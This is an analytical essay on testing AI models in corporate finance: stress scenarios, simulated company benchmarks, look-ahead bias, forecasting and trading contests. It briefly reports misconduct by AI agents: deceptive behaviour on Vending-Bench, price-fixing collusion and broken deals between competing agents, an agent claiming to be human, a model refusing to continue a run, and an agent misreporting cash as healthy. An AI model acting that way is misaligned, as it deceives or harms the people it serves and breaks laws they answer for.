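Even a perfect simulator needs a starting scenario. Banks and their supervisors test resilience with stress scenarios, which describe severe but believable events, such as a recession after an energy shock. People usually write these by hand, but an AI system can write hundreds.

Soleimani (2025), in *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, describes a system that turns such stories into losses. Its latest results use GPT-5.6 Luna and an older, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with data from August 2026. The system works as follows:

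1. The language model receives a country's economic forecast and one of 30 prompts, each describing a type of crisis. It writes a story and gives figures for economic growth, inflation and the central bank's interest rate in late 2027.
2. A program subtracts the baseline. GPT's average scenario for the United States had the economy shrinking by 2.0%, about 4.1 percentage points below the forecast.
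3. The program converts these shocks into market movements. It assumes that shares fall by 3.5% over a quarter for each point of lost growth, which in this case makes about 14%.
4. It simulates 20,000 possible quarters for a portfolio of 60% US shares, 30% government bonds and 10% gold, and finds the loss that only the worst 5% of them exceed.

In the historical data, that loss was 4.9% of the portfolio. Under GPT's scenarios, it averaged about 19%, or 3.9 times as much. But the result depends heavily on the assumed 3.5% in the third step. Soleimani tried to estimate that figure from 43 quarters of US data, but the estimated relationship had the wrong sign.

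The scenarios' severity came mostly from the prompts, which each suggested a range for the loss of growth. GPT's averages were within 0.2 points of the middle of each range, although the prompt included an instruction not to default to the middle. Without the ranges, its recessions were about 1.6 points milder, and the loss multiple fell by 17%. The ten most severe scenarios all came from one prompt about a currency and funding crisis in emerging markets. When a company asks an AI system how bad things could get, the answer may therefore repeat the company's own assumption with a convincing explanation.

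The system checks plausibility with fixed rules. It rejects a scenario if, for example, growth is above 10% or below -10%, inflation is above 20%, or the figures contradict each other without a good explanation. A second check scores the explanation and the fit between the figures. The two checks together rejected only 0.2% of GPT's scenarios and 11.4% of Llama's. Soleimani notes that passing shows only that a scenario is well formed and consistent, since no expert rated the scenarios and nobody compared them with real crises.

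The stories and the figures also matched poorly. A separate language model rated how severe each story sounded, and its ratings had a correlation of only −0.12 with GPT's growth figures, so worse stories came with only slightly deeper recessions on average. Nobody has checked the rating model against expert opinion, so it may be unreliable. Still, the mismatch is a problem for a risk committee that debates the story while the figures go into the company's plans. In about 90% of Llama's scenarios, the change it stated didn't even match the figures it gave.

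*Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) defines plausibility statistically and uses no language model. The method finds the combinations of shocks that are most likely if a large loss occurs, and counts a scenario as plausible if it is close to one of them. Suppose a company gets into trouble when its fall in sales and its rise in costs, each measured in standard deviations, add up to 4. If the two are independent and normally distributed, a fall in sales of 2 with a rise in costs of 2 is about 55 times as likely as a fall in sales of 4 with no change in costs. A manager who writes a scenario by hand might well choose the collapse in sales and miss the more likely combination.

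Deo's method then stretches past observations into more extreme ones while keeping the likely combinations. In tests on two simulated financial networks, it recovered the pattern of large losses even where other methods produced no severe cases. The method needs a formula for the loss and enough data on each risk, and it assumes that extreme events follow the pattern of the past. A language model can suggest a risk that does not appear in the company's data. Soleimani recommends using a language model to describe how a crisis would spread and which industries it would hit, while a regulator or risk committee decides how severe the crisis should be.

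## How well do they manage a company's money over months and years?

The tests described so far each involved a single choice, such as one loan, one discount or one measure before a crash. A CFO makes hundreds of choices in a row, and each one changes what the company can afford next. Researchers have used four simulated companies, all with results from 2026, to test whether AI agents can manage such a sequence. In each, the best agent did worse than the people or the fixed-rule program it was compared with. Some of those people or programs had advantages that a real company wouldn't offer, so how much the results mean depends on the simulator.

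### Eleven years at a simulated lender

In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) built EnterpriseArena, a simulated consumer lender that an agent runs for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash, no debt and 5,000 borrowers with an average loan of $10,000. Its margins and customer growth vary randomly from month to month. Interest rates and stock market conditions follow their real path from 2015 to 2025, with the dates disguised. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

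Each month the agent can make up to 20 tool calls to check the cash balance, read internal records, study the market or build a cash flow forecast. It must then choose to close the books, try to raise money or wait, so it can't close the books and try to raise money in the same month. Closing the books produces accurate accounts, and without it the agent sees only raw records and old reports.

The agent can raise money by selling new shares or borrowing. The chance of success is a market factor multiplied by a company factor. For shares, the company factor is 0.75^n after n successful sales, or 42% after three. For loans, it starts to fall when debt exceeds half of equity and reaches zero when debt is about 1.17 times equity. A successful request brings in 70% to 100% of the amount requested, one to six months later. If requests succeed half the time and the company has three months of cash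 left, a single request has only a 25% chance of bringing in money within those three months.

A run that reaches the end gets a score of

5 × revenue over the last 12 months + cash − $5,000 × number of tool calls

Two finance professionals, one with more than 8 years of experience and the other with more than 14, ran the same company with the same tools. The table compares them with five of the 11 AI models.

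| | Runs that lasted 132 months | Average score | Average money raised | Months spent closing the books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two professionals | 100% | $152.2 million | $207.1 million | 94.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | $78.8 million | $92.4 million | 28.1% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | $29.2 million | $73.0 million | 9.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | $26.1 million | $61.9 million | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | $16.0 million | $25.9 million | 0.0% |
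| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0 | $1.7 million | 0.6% |

Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the simulated economy turned bad. The professionals had built up more than $150 million in cash during the first 20 months, while most of the models still had little more than the original $15 million.

### Waiting, and forecasting without acting

Han and colleagues traced two failed runs month by month. In the first, GPT-5.4 identified the main danger immediately. Over the previous year, the lender's operations had brought in only $170,000, while loan growth had used $52.1 million. The model then ran a 12-month forecast with the tool's default assumptions. The forecast showed cash doubling to $30.6 million, and the model then disregarded the danger.

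GPT-5.4 waited every month from then on. Cash rose to $40.3 million in month 24 and then fell. By the last months, GPT-5.4 had stopped checking the balance and was working from old figures. In month 58 it described cash as healthy at $6.3 million when the company had $0.55 million left, and the run ended a month later. One reason it gave for not raising money was to avoid diluting shareholders, although the score doesn't include dilution.

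Qwen3.5-397B ran many forecasts, and many of them assumed that loans would grow by 2% or 3% a month, while the actual loans shrank from $29.3 million to $27.5 million. None of the three actions lets the agent set loan growth, so this growth was only an assumption in the forecasts. As with the missed footnote in the loan example, running more scenarios couldn't expose a wrong input that they all shared. The model never closed the books, and it first asked for money in month 33, when the company had $261,000 left.

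Both runs show a failure to act on falling cash, and that failure doesn't depend on how the benchmark calculates its score. The professionals avoided it mostly by closing the books almost every month, whereas GPT-5.4 waited in 99% of months. Closing the books is a better use of a quiet month than waiting because it doesn't lower the score.

### Weak points in the lender test

Han and colleagues' headline figure is that 16% of runs survived, but the survival rates of the 11 models average 19%. The paper gives that average as 26%, which is correct only if the professionals are included. Its average score of $28.2 million also includes them, and falls to $16.9 million without them. The 16% could come from leaving out Gemini 3.1 Pro, since the other ten models had 8 survivals in 50 runs. Gemini's 50% survival rate is impossible with five runs, so it must have had a different number of runs.

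Han and colleagues also emphasise that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, beat far larger ones. It has 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while a larger model in the same family has 397 billion. Qwen3.5-9B survived four runs out of five and the larger model survived one, but a gap that large would appear about one time in five even if the two were equally good. Qwen3.5-9B was also the best of 11 models, so its score probably includes some luck. Its true survival rate could plausibly be as low as 28%.

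The rules for raising money are a bigger problem. The published averages imply that each professional raised money successfully about three times and Qwen3.5-9B about four times, but the professionals got about $69 million each time, compared with $24 million. The published formula for success doesn't include the amount requested, so a huge request is as likely to succeed as a small one. On average, the professionals sold $131.1 million of new shares in a company whose existing shares were worth $105 million at the start. A real company of that size would struggle to sell that much.

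Money raised from outsiders counts towards the score. Cash made up about 90% of the professionals' average score, and the formula doesn't subtract debt the company still owes. A CFO who borrowed $50 million shortly before the end and left it in the bank would score almost $50 million more. The test therefore rewards raising a lot of money early, and is a much weaker measure of how well a CFO runs a lending business.

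The human comparison also rests on only two people, who seem to have followed different plans. The published spread implies that one borrowed about $152 million and the other nothing. These two are probably the experts who checked the simulator's output, because their years of experience match. If they checked it before they played, they may have known that a downturn was coming, because the economy follows the same path in every run.

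### Three other simulated companies

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a start-up that sells software subscriptions. The agent begins with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has after 500 days. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds product development and negotiates with large clients. It has to infer how satisfied customers are and what they would pay from cancellations, support requests and simulated social media posts. Spending comes long before income. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 but ended at $12.6 million.

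In the results from July 2026, 16 models ran the company three times each. Even in their best runs, only three ended with more than the $1 million they started with: Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Four models went bankrupt in all three runs. A program without a language model made $15.8 million. It kept its prices fixed and spent fixed daily amounts on advertising and product development for a single group of customers.

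The program had two advantages over the models. Chen and his co-authors tried 24 versions of it on the same simulated market and reported the best one. The program also chose its advertising channels from the simulator's table of what works for each group, which the models had to discover by experiment. The models' scores also overstate their typical performance, because each is the best of three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two.

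The ranking against the program has also changed once. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* gives the first results, from June, as $47.15 million for Fable 5, $27.8 million for Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5. All three beat the program, which ended with $15.8 million in both June and July. In July, GPT-5.5's best run ended with about $33,000. Since the program's score didn't change, the difference probably came from the agents' runs or set-up rather than the simulated market. In June, one Fable 5 run stopped because the model refused to continue, and Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests in the other two Fable 5 runs.

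*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses in other countries. The agent starts with $80,000. Products, supplier prices and delivery times come from real listings on Alibaba.com, whose owner employs most of the researchers. Some markets require permits, and the agent pays fines if it sells there without them. The final score includes unsold stock at a reduced value.

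Fifteen models ran the shop ten times each, in results published in August. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, finishing with an average of $188,488, and MiniMax M2.5 did worst, with $20,856. The models lost money in 51% of runs, and only four avoided a loss in every run. The best program the researchers wrote finished with $436,195. It updates its estimates of demand as sales come in and moves money towards the products that sell. Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 30% as much profit as that program.

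Some agents invested too little and others lost money on what they sold. Qwen 3.7 Max invested only 22% of its starting capital. In one MiniMax M2.5 run, a pricing program set the same price for a product in every country, ignoring differences in freight and tariffs, and 98 of 142 orders sold below cost. That model also paid an average of $51,750 in fines, almost nine-tenths of its average loss. But an agent can recover from a bad start. In one GPT-5.5 run, the shop had no cash and about $90,000 in stock by day 19. The model sold off slow-moving products, paused advertising and raised its prices to cover costs, and the shop kept operating.

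The simplest of the four companies is the vending machine in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent runs it for a simulated year, starting with $500, and must deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs. On 23 September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. *Vending-Bench 2* by the research organisation Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

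| Test and date of results | Starting cash | Best AI model | Comparison | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseArena, March | $15 million | Qwen3.5-9B, $78.8 million (a score, not cash) | $152.2 million | Two professionals who ran the company |
| CEO-Bench, July | $1 million | Claude Fable 5, $12.6 million (best of three runs) | $15.8 million | Best of 24 versions of a fixed program |
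| Business Arena, August | $80,000 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, $188,488 (average of ten runs) | $436,195 | Best program written by the researchers |
| Vending-Bench 2, September | $500 | GPT-6 Astra, $15,515 (average of five runs) | About $63,000 | Estimate by Andon Labs |

Only EnterpriseArena compares the models with people who actually did the task.

### Planning, harness or simulator?

The four tests rank the models in quite different orders, which suggests that they don't measure one general skill of managing money. Claude Opus 4.7 came third on Vending-Bench 2 with $10,937, while the newer Fable 5 averaged about $5,700. On CEO-Bench, Fable 5 made $12.6 million in its best run, while Opus 4.7 ended its best run with $70,620, well below the $1 million it started with. Some habits do carry over between tests. Qwen 3.7 Max, for example, left most of its money idle in Business Arena, and on CEO-Bench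 it survived all three runs but never got back to its starting cash.

Some evidence suggests that planning matters. In CEO-Bench, each agent had to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. During the first weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three of the models that went bankrupt in every run. They also spent more of their advertising money on the channels that worked best. How often the word "if" appears in a model's notes is a much weaker measure of planning, because a model can write many conditions and follow none of them.

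The harness also makes a large difference. When Chen and colleagues ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex instead of their own simple harness, both models took fewer steps per simulated day and earned less. Claude Code and Codex are designed for programming, and the researchers suspect that their built-in instructions are less suited to running a company.

The harness also determines what the agent can remember. CEO-Bench clears the conversation at the start of every simulated week and leaves the agent only its instructions and a file of its own notes. EnterpriseArena does much the same each month and automatically shows only the five latest notes. GPT-5.4's use of old cash figures may be partly due to that design, although it could have checked the balance with one tool call. Results for the model alone may not apply to a finished product, so a company that wants to use an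 agent for this work should test the whole product.

How a simulator scores the final result also affects what the agents do. CEO-Bench counts only cash on the last day, so a company with no customers can score well. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run had no customers left by day 420, and Opus 4.8's had lost all of its customers around the middle of the run. Losing customers this way can make sense for the score, but it would be a strange way to run a business that is meant to continue. Vending-Bench 2 scores the bank balance, which doesn't show how the agent earned the money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive behaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, better behaviour by Opus 4.8, and worse behaviour again by Fable 5.

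In another version, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email each other. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), they began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Price-fixing is illegal in the United States and many other countries, so a firm whose agent fixed prices could face penalties that the score doesn't count.

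Business Arena makes the most serious attempt to rule out shortcuts. Pan and colleagues wrote programs that use each feature of the simulator properly, ignore it or misuse it, and compared their results. Choosing products by evidence of demand earned $63,600 more than the better of two crude alternatives, which were buying in bulk without looking and buying only the cheapest goods. Pricing to cover all costs earned $50,300 more than an extreme markup, which did better than pricing near cost. Sensible behaviour therefore earned more than these shortcuts, but the comparison can only rule out shortcuts that the researchers thought of.

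The same tests also show that this market is much easier to read than a real one. The simulator's public signals reproduce the hidden ranking of opportunities with a correlation of 0.972. The researchers' best program uses only information that agents can also see, but they knew which information to use when they wrote it. A real shopkeeper has neither such clear signals nor that knowledge, so the program's $436,195 and the models' profits probably both overstate what the same methods would earn in a real market.

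### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Only Vending-Bench 2 has published scores for a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra. That model's balance was 39% higher than Claude Opus 5's, which narrowed the gap to the estimated $63,000, but it was still only about a quarter of that amount. The estimate is rough because no group of people ran the machine under the same conditions.

On CEO-Bench in July, newer versions usually did better than the ones they replaced. Opus 4.8's best run made $2.4 million while Opus 4.7's ended with $70,620, and GPT-5.6 Sol's made $11.3 million while GPT-5.5's ended with about $33,000. In Business Arena, however, the best model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February, before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. EnterpriseArena's results date from March, and its models are all at least one generation old. None of these three tests includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2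 or Gemini 4. These models would probably score higher, since newer models have made large gains in reading accounts and building financial models, but how much higher is unknown.

### Real shops and vending machines

Andon Labs, which makes Vending-Bench, also lets agents run real businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The agents decide what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, and Andon Labs' staff can restock the machines for a fee.

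The early results were poor. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the first machine, at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, initially lost money and gave staff steep discounts when they pressed for them. The agent also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. In a trial at a newspaper's offices, Futurism reports, one agent ran a vending kiosk with $1,000 while a second acted as chief executive. The business ended in financial ruin after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The trial used older models, and office staff have more reason to tease an agent than ordinary customers do.

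The largest trial is a shop in San Francisco that opened in 2026. Andon Labs gave $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. The lease lasts three years and costs $7,500 a month, so the $100,000 would cover about 13 months of rent if Luna spent nothing on wages or stock. Andon Labs' founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, told Observer that they care less about the shop's profit than about finding out what Luna can't do.

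## Do good test results carry over to real use?

Trials in real conditions, like Luna's shop, are rare. Most forecasting tests use past events because the outcomes are known, but a model may have read about those outcomes during training. The best AI systems now predict future public events about as accurately as very good human forecasters. In trading, most systems have trailed simple benchmarks. A field study found that accountants worked faster with AI, but its reported results don't show whether their clients made better decisions.

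### How the answer gets into the test

A backtest tests a model on past data. Suppose a lender wants to know whether a model can predict which companies will cut their investment. It gives the model accounts from the end of 2019, asks for a forecast for 2020, and compares the forecast with what happened. If the model's training text runs to 2024, it includes articles about how those companies fared in the pandemic. A correct forecast may then come from the accounts or from memory, and the lender can't tell which from the score.

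A model can score well on past cases because it remembers their outcomes. This look-ahead bias cast doubt on the restatement study. Suppose a model recalls the outcome in 40% of cases and guesses at random between two outcomes in the rest. It will be right 40% + 30% = 70% of the time. On next year's companies, whose outcomes it can't recall, it will be right half the time.

To measure a model's memory of share price movements, Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual US shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always naming the more common direction. For periods after the model's training text ended, the correlation fell to 0.25 and was no longer reliably different from zero.

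Test data can also include information that wasn't available when the decision had to be made. Wang tested a rule that buys a share for one day after a headline reports good results and bets against it after bad ones. With headlines matched to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade on 2026 data. But 178 of the headlines came out after the market had closed, so the rule was trading on them at prices set before they were published. With the real publication times and the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade. A company that tests an agent on its own history can make the same mistake if it uses the final accounts instead of the provisional figures that managers had at the time.

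### A regression that detects remembered outcomes

Gao, Jiang and Yan, who also retrained Qwen to curb its overreaction, developed a test for look-ahead bias. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) applies it to Llama-3.3-70B, whose training text ends in December 2023.

The researchers first give the model only a company's name and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The probabilities it gives to "up" and "down" add up to L, a measure of recall that runs from 0 to 1. In July 2020, for example, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the name and that date, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%.

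In a separate request, the model reads a headline and rates it as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. This rating is the forecast, S. Gao and his co-authors then estimate

next-day return = φ × S + η × L + δ × (S × L) + company and date effects + error

Here φ is the extra return associated with each one-step rise in the forecast when the model recalls nothing, and η allows returns to differ on days that the model recalls. The important coefficient is δ, which measures how much more return is associated with each step when the model recalls the outcome. A forecast based only on the headline should not work better on those days, so a positive δ signals contamination.

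Across 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, φ was 0.141 and δ was 0.162, more than three standard errors above zero. Moving from neutral to good was therefore associated with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher when L was 0 and 0.30 points higher when L was 1.

On 7,568 headlines from 2024, after the cutoff, the model's recall vanished. L was below 0.0001 in every query, and δ was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The forecasts still predicted returns. A one-step rise in the forecast went with a return 0.44 points higher, compared with an average of 0.21 points before the cutoff. The model's ability on this task therefore did not depend on memory alone.

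The change in δ is weaker evidence than it looks, because L was close to zero for every headline in 2024 and the regression had almost no variation from which to estimate δ. The fall in L to near zero is better evidence that the earlier answers came from memory. A positive δ could also have another cause, since recall peaked in 2020, a year of intense news coverage, and headlines may move prices more at such times.

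Gao and colleagues repeated the exercise with a decision that companies make themselves, how much to invest. The model read transcripts of calls between executives and analysts and predicted investment two quarters ahead. δ was again positive, but only just significant. A forecast one step higher went with investment 0.55 percentage points higher as a share of assets before the cutoff, and 0.23 points higher after it. The later sample covers only three quarters and uses different statistical controls, so the fall may not reflect the bias alone, but it is a reason not to plan around the earlier figure.

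### Attempts to correct the bias

The simplest corrections are to hide names or to tell the model to ignore what it knows about later events. Li, Wang and Ma (2026) tried both in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, along with their own method, FinCAD. Eleven small models traded a fund that follows the S&P 500 index, first on data from 2010 to 2020 and then on data from 2025, after every model's training cutoff. The researchers ranked the models by Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above that of a safe investment by how much the return fluctuates. If a correction works, the ranking on the old data should move closer to the 2025 ranking.

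| Correction applied to the 2010–2020 test | Average rank correlation with 2025 results |
|---|---|
| None | 0.779 |
| Company and fund names hidden | 0.547 |
| Stronger instruction not to use later knowledge | 0.482 |
| FinCAD | 0.846 |

Hiding names made results on the old test a worse guide to results on the later one. This may be because the remaining text can still identify a company, as it often did in the restatement study. Hiding names also removes information that a forecaster could properly use. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this loss did more damage than the bias. Telling a model to forget later events leaves the knowledge in the model, and *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a finding that such instructions fail to reproduce real ignorance of those events.

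FinCAD works on the scores that a model gives to each possible next word. It collects one set of scores from the normal request, with the financial data, and another from a prompt designed to bring out what the model remembers about that company and date. It then calculates

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the data − α × score from memory

If "buy" scores 2.0 with the data and 3.0 from memory, while "hold" scores 1.8 and 1.0, the model would choose "buy" without the correction. With α at 0.5, the correction lowers "buy" to 1.5 and raises "hold" to 2.2, so the model chooses "hold". FinCAD sets α higher for companies and dates on which the model is unusually confident without any data.

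For one model, Qwen2.5-14B, this cut the return on five large US shares in the old period by an average of 45%. An investment of $100,000 in Nvidia shares grew to $237,000 instead of $1.09 million. In 2025 the average result changed by less than 2%. Another model, Phi-4, produced identical results in 2025 with and without FinCAD, because α was zero on every trading day. That shows only that the method switches off when it should. It is harder to tell whether the method removes only the effect of memory when it is on, because nobody knows how much of the original return came from memory. The correction can also have side effects. At a fixed strength, it lowered one small model's score on school mathematics problems by 21 points.

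In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, Merchant and Levy (2025) steer a large model with two small ones, one given extra training on the knowledge to forget and the other on the knowledge to keep. The difference between the small models' scores adjusts the large model's choice of words. This clearly reduced the large model's recall of past company takeovers, with almost no loss on a test of general knowledge. But the method can become unstable if the small models use a different answer format from the large one.

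Roy and colleagues tried to filter out contaminated forecasts using statistical signs that a model has seen a text before. They tested seven models on 50 large US companies. The signs seemed to work until the researchers adjusted for differences in scale between models. After that, the signs were about as accurate as a coin toss at identifying which models had seen text from a given date. No filter improved returns relative to risk after trading costs, and dropping the weakest model did better than every filter.

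An earlier version of the same paper reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11, which would be exceptional for any strategy, and the researchers have withdrawn it. They had charged trading costs to the rival strategies but not to their own. They had also treated test dates about 21 calendar days apart as consecutive, which they say inflated every Sharpe ratio by a factor of about 4.5. A company reading a vendor's backtest can ask about both errors without knowing anything about language models.

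Estimates of the size of the bias vary. Roy and colleagues cite a study in which models trained only on text from before each test date did about as well as a much larger ordinary model, which suggests that the bias in forecasts from news is modest. In another study they cite, a DeepSeek model's returns fell by about 22 percentage points after its training cutoff. Testing only on events after the cutoff is safest, but it leaves little data. In Wang's runs, estimates of stock-picking skill from a year of daily returns had a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so an agent would have to beat its benchmark by about 14 points a year for luck to be an unlikely explanation.

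### Live forecasts of public events

ForecastBench avoids look-ahead bias by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Half of its questions come from data series such as economic statistics and share prices, and half come from forecasting platforms, some of which are markets where people bet on the outcome. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. On a preliminary ranking that uses only the data series, 17 systems scored above the superforecasters.

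The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in July 2024, and the institute extrapolates from those to today's questions. It planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that they worked largely alone and did little updating, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. The firm has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair.

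A simpler benchmark is the market price, because on the betting questions each system could see a recent one. A system could copy it and look well informed. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, worked out what copying would earn on ForecastBench's scale. That scale starts from the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The index is then

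(1 − √Brier score) × 100

Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50. Copying the price shown gives about 70.9.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than copying the price in the prompt. Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with a price ten days newer than that one. None reliably beat the newer price after a correction for the number of comparisons, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close.

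A company that wants to know whether a large customer will renew its contract has no market price to copy. The 51.5 is the more worrying figure for such questions, but it comes from models without search or other tools, so an agent with access to the customer's history should do better. Finding and weighing evidence matters more here than adjusting a price. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest rate decisions and found that it only matched the market, partly because it relied on market prices for its forecasts.

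### Trading after the cutoff

AI models mostly lost money in early live trading contests. In the Alpha Arena contest run by the start-up Nof1 in autumn 2025, six models traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks with $10,000 each. Four lost money, and ChatGPT lost 63%, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*. In a later round with US technology shares, eight models entered four two-week contests. They made a profit in six of the 32 results and together lost about a third of their capital, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. One model made 158 trades and another made 1,418 under the same instructions.

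In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) followed several hundred agents that traded on live cryptocurrency prices from June to August 2026, mostly with virtual money. Over the last four days measured, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. Over a week, 15% of the agents were in profit, compared with 53% of the traders. Both periods are too short to judge skill, as even two weeks would be. The virtual accounts paid no funding charges and always traded at the current price, so real accounts would probably have done worse.

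Wang's newest test replays the US market from 2 January to 11 November 2026. It shows each headline only after its publication time, which makes the test repeatable. The six models were small or mid-sized, and none was among the strongest available. Three had training cutoffs before the period began, and three had cutoffs during it.

| Strategy in 2026 | Return |
|---|---|
| Six AI models, average of each | −0.6% to 8.1% |
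| Fund that follows the S&P 500 | 12.1% |
| Rule that follows price trends | 19.0% |

The models trailed partly because they kept an average of 43% of the money out of shares. To measure stock picking separately, Wang calculated each run's alpha, which is the return left after subtracting what is explained by the market as a whole and by broad styles, such as buying recent winners. Across 91 runs in three periods, including 2020 and 2022, no run had a statistically significant alpha. Removing the headlines, or replacing them with headlines about other companies, made no reliable difference to two models' returns.

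Luck also affects results, so a single contest can't reliably rank similar models. Two runs of the same model that differed only in a random setting ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, more than half the gap between the best and worst models of 2026. The agents were better at following instructions. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to hold at least 30% cash in uncertain markets, the share of its money in stocks fell by about 30 percentage points across six paired tests.

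Two tests with high returns offer little evidence that AI is good at picking shares. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a virtual account gained 34.5% from 11 March to 28 August 2026, while the S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%, though the account had a larger fall along the way. The account ran on fixed fallback rules instead of the language models' analysis, so the result is evidence about a strategy of buying recent winners, not about AI judgement. In a test on Chinese shares with hidden names, five of ten models beat the index, and Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3% against the index's 36.9%. However, *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement) reports that the best stock-picking alpha was only 0.2%, from Claude Opus 4.7, and that the other nine were negative.

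Trading is an unusually hard test because prices already reflect what other traders know, whereas forecasting next quarter's cash doesn't require outguessing a market. Poor trading results are therefore weak evidence about whether an agent can prepare a useful budget, and the forecasting results are encouraging on that point. A finance team can still check whether the agent's forecasts beat a simple rule, such as last year's figure plus average growth, before it pays for anything more elaborate.

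### What changes when accountants use AI

Field evidence on finance teams is mostly about speed. Choi and Xie (*Human + AI in Accounting*, 2025) surveyed 277 accountants and worked with an AI accounting software company to analyse hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and medium-sized companies. The accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week and moved about 8.5% of their time from routine work to higher-level tasks.

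The 55% refers to clients served in a typical week. CFO Brew (2025) points out that the total number of different clients did not differ significantly. For example, an accountant with 30 clients might work for 15 or 16 of them in a typical week instead of 10. That could mean better service, but the accountant would still have 30 clients.

Accountants who used AI also closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, which can reveal a cash problem in a small company a week earlier. The number of separate accounts used to classify transactions rose by 12%, according to PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?*. The added detail is only an indirect sign of quality, because payments can still be filed under the wrong account. These figures also compare users with non-users, so the differences may partly reflect the kind of accountant who adopts new software early.

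The study also found signs that errors were getting through. Junior accountants were more likely to accept AI output even when the system had marked it as uncertain, and they gained less from it, according to Stanford's Graduate School of Business. CFO Dive reports that 62% of accountants in the survey were concerned about errors.

In their 2024 registration of the project, *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, Choi and Xie listed questions about reporting quality, efficiency, accountants' careers, and whether AI produces accounting information that improves how companies operate. The last question matters most for decisions, but it can't be answered from the reported findings on speed, volume and ledger detail, because a company could receive its accounts a week earlier and still take on too much debt.

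### Losses in use, and whether decisions improve

The most detailed record of costly errors comes from Barton and colleagues, who followed agents that traded with borrowed money. The exchange closes a position of this kind when its losses have used up most of the trader's stake. This happened to only 3.2% of 6,400 positions, but those accounted for 74% of gross losses.

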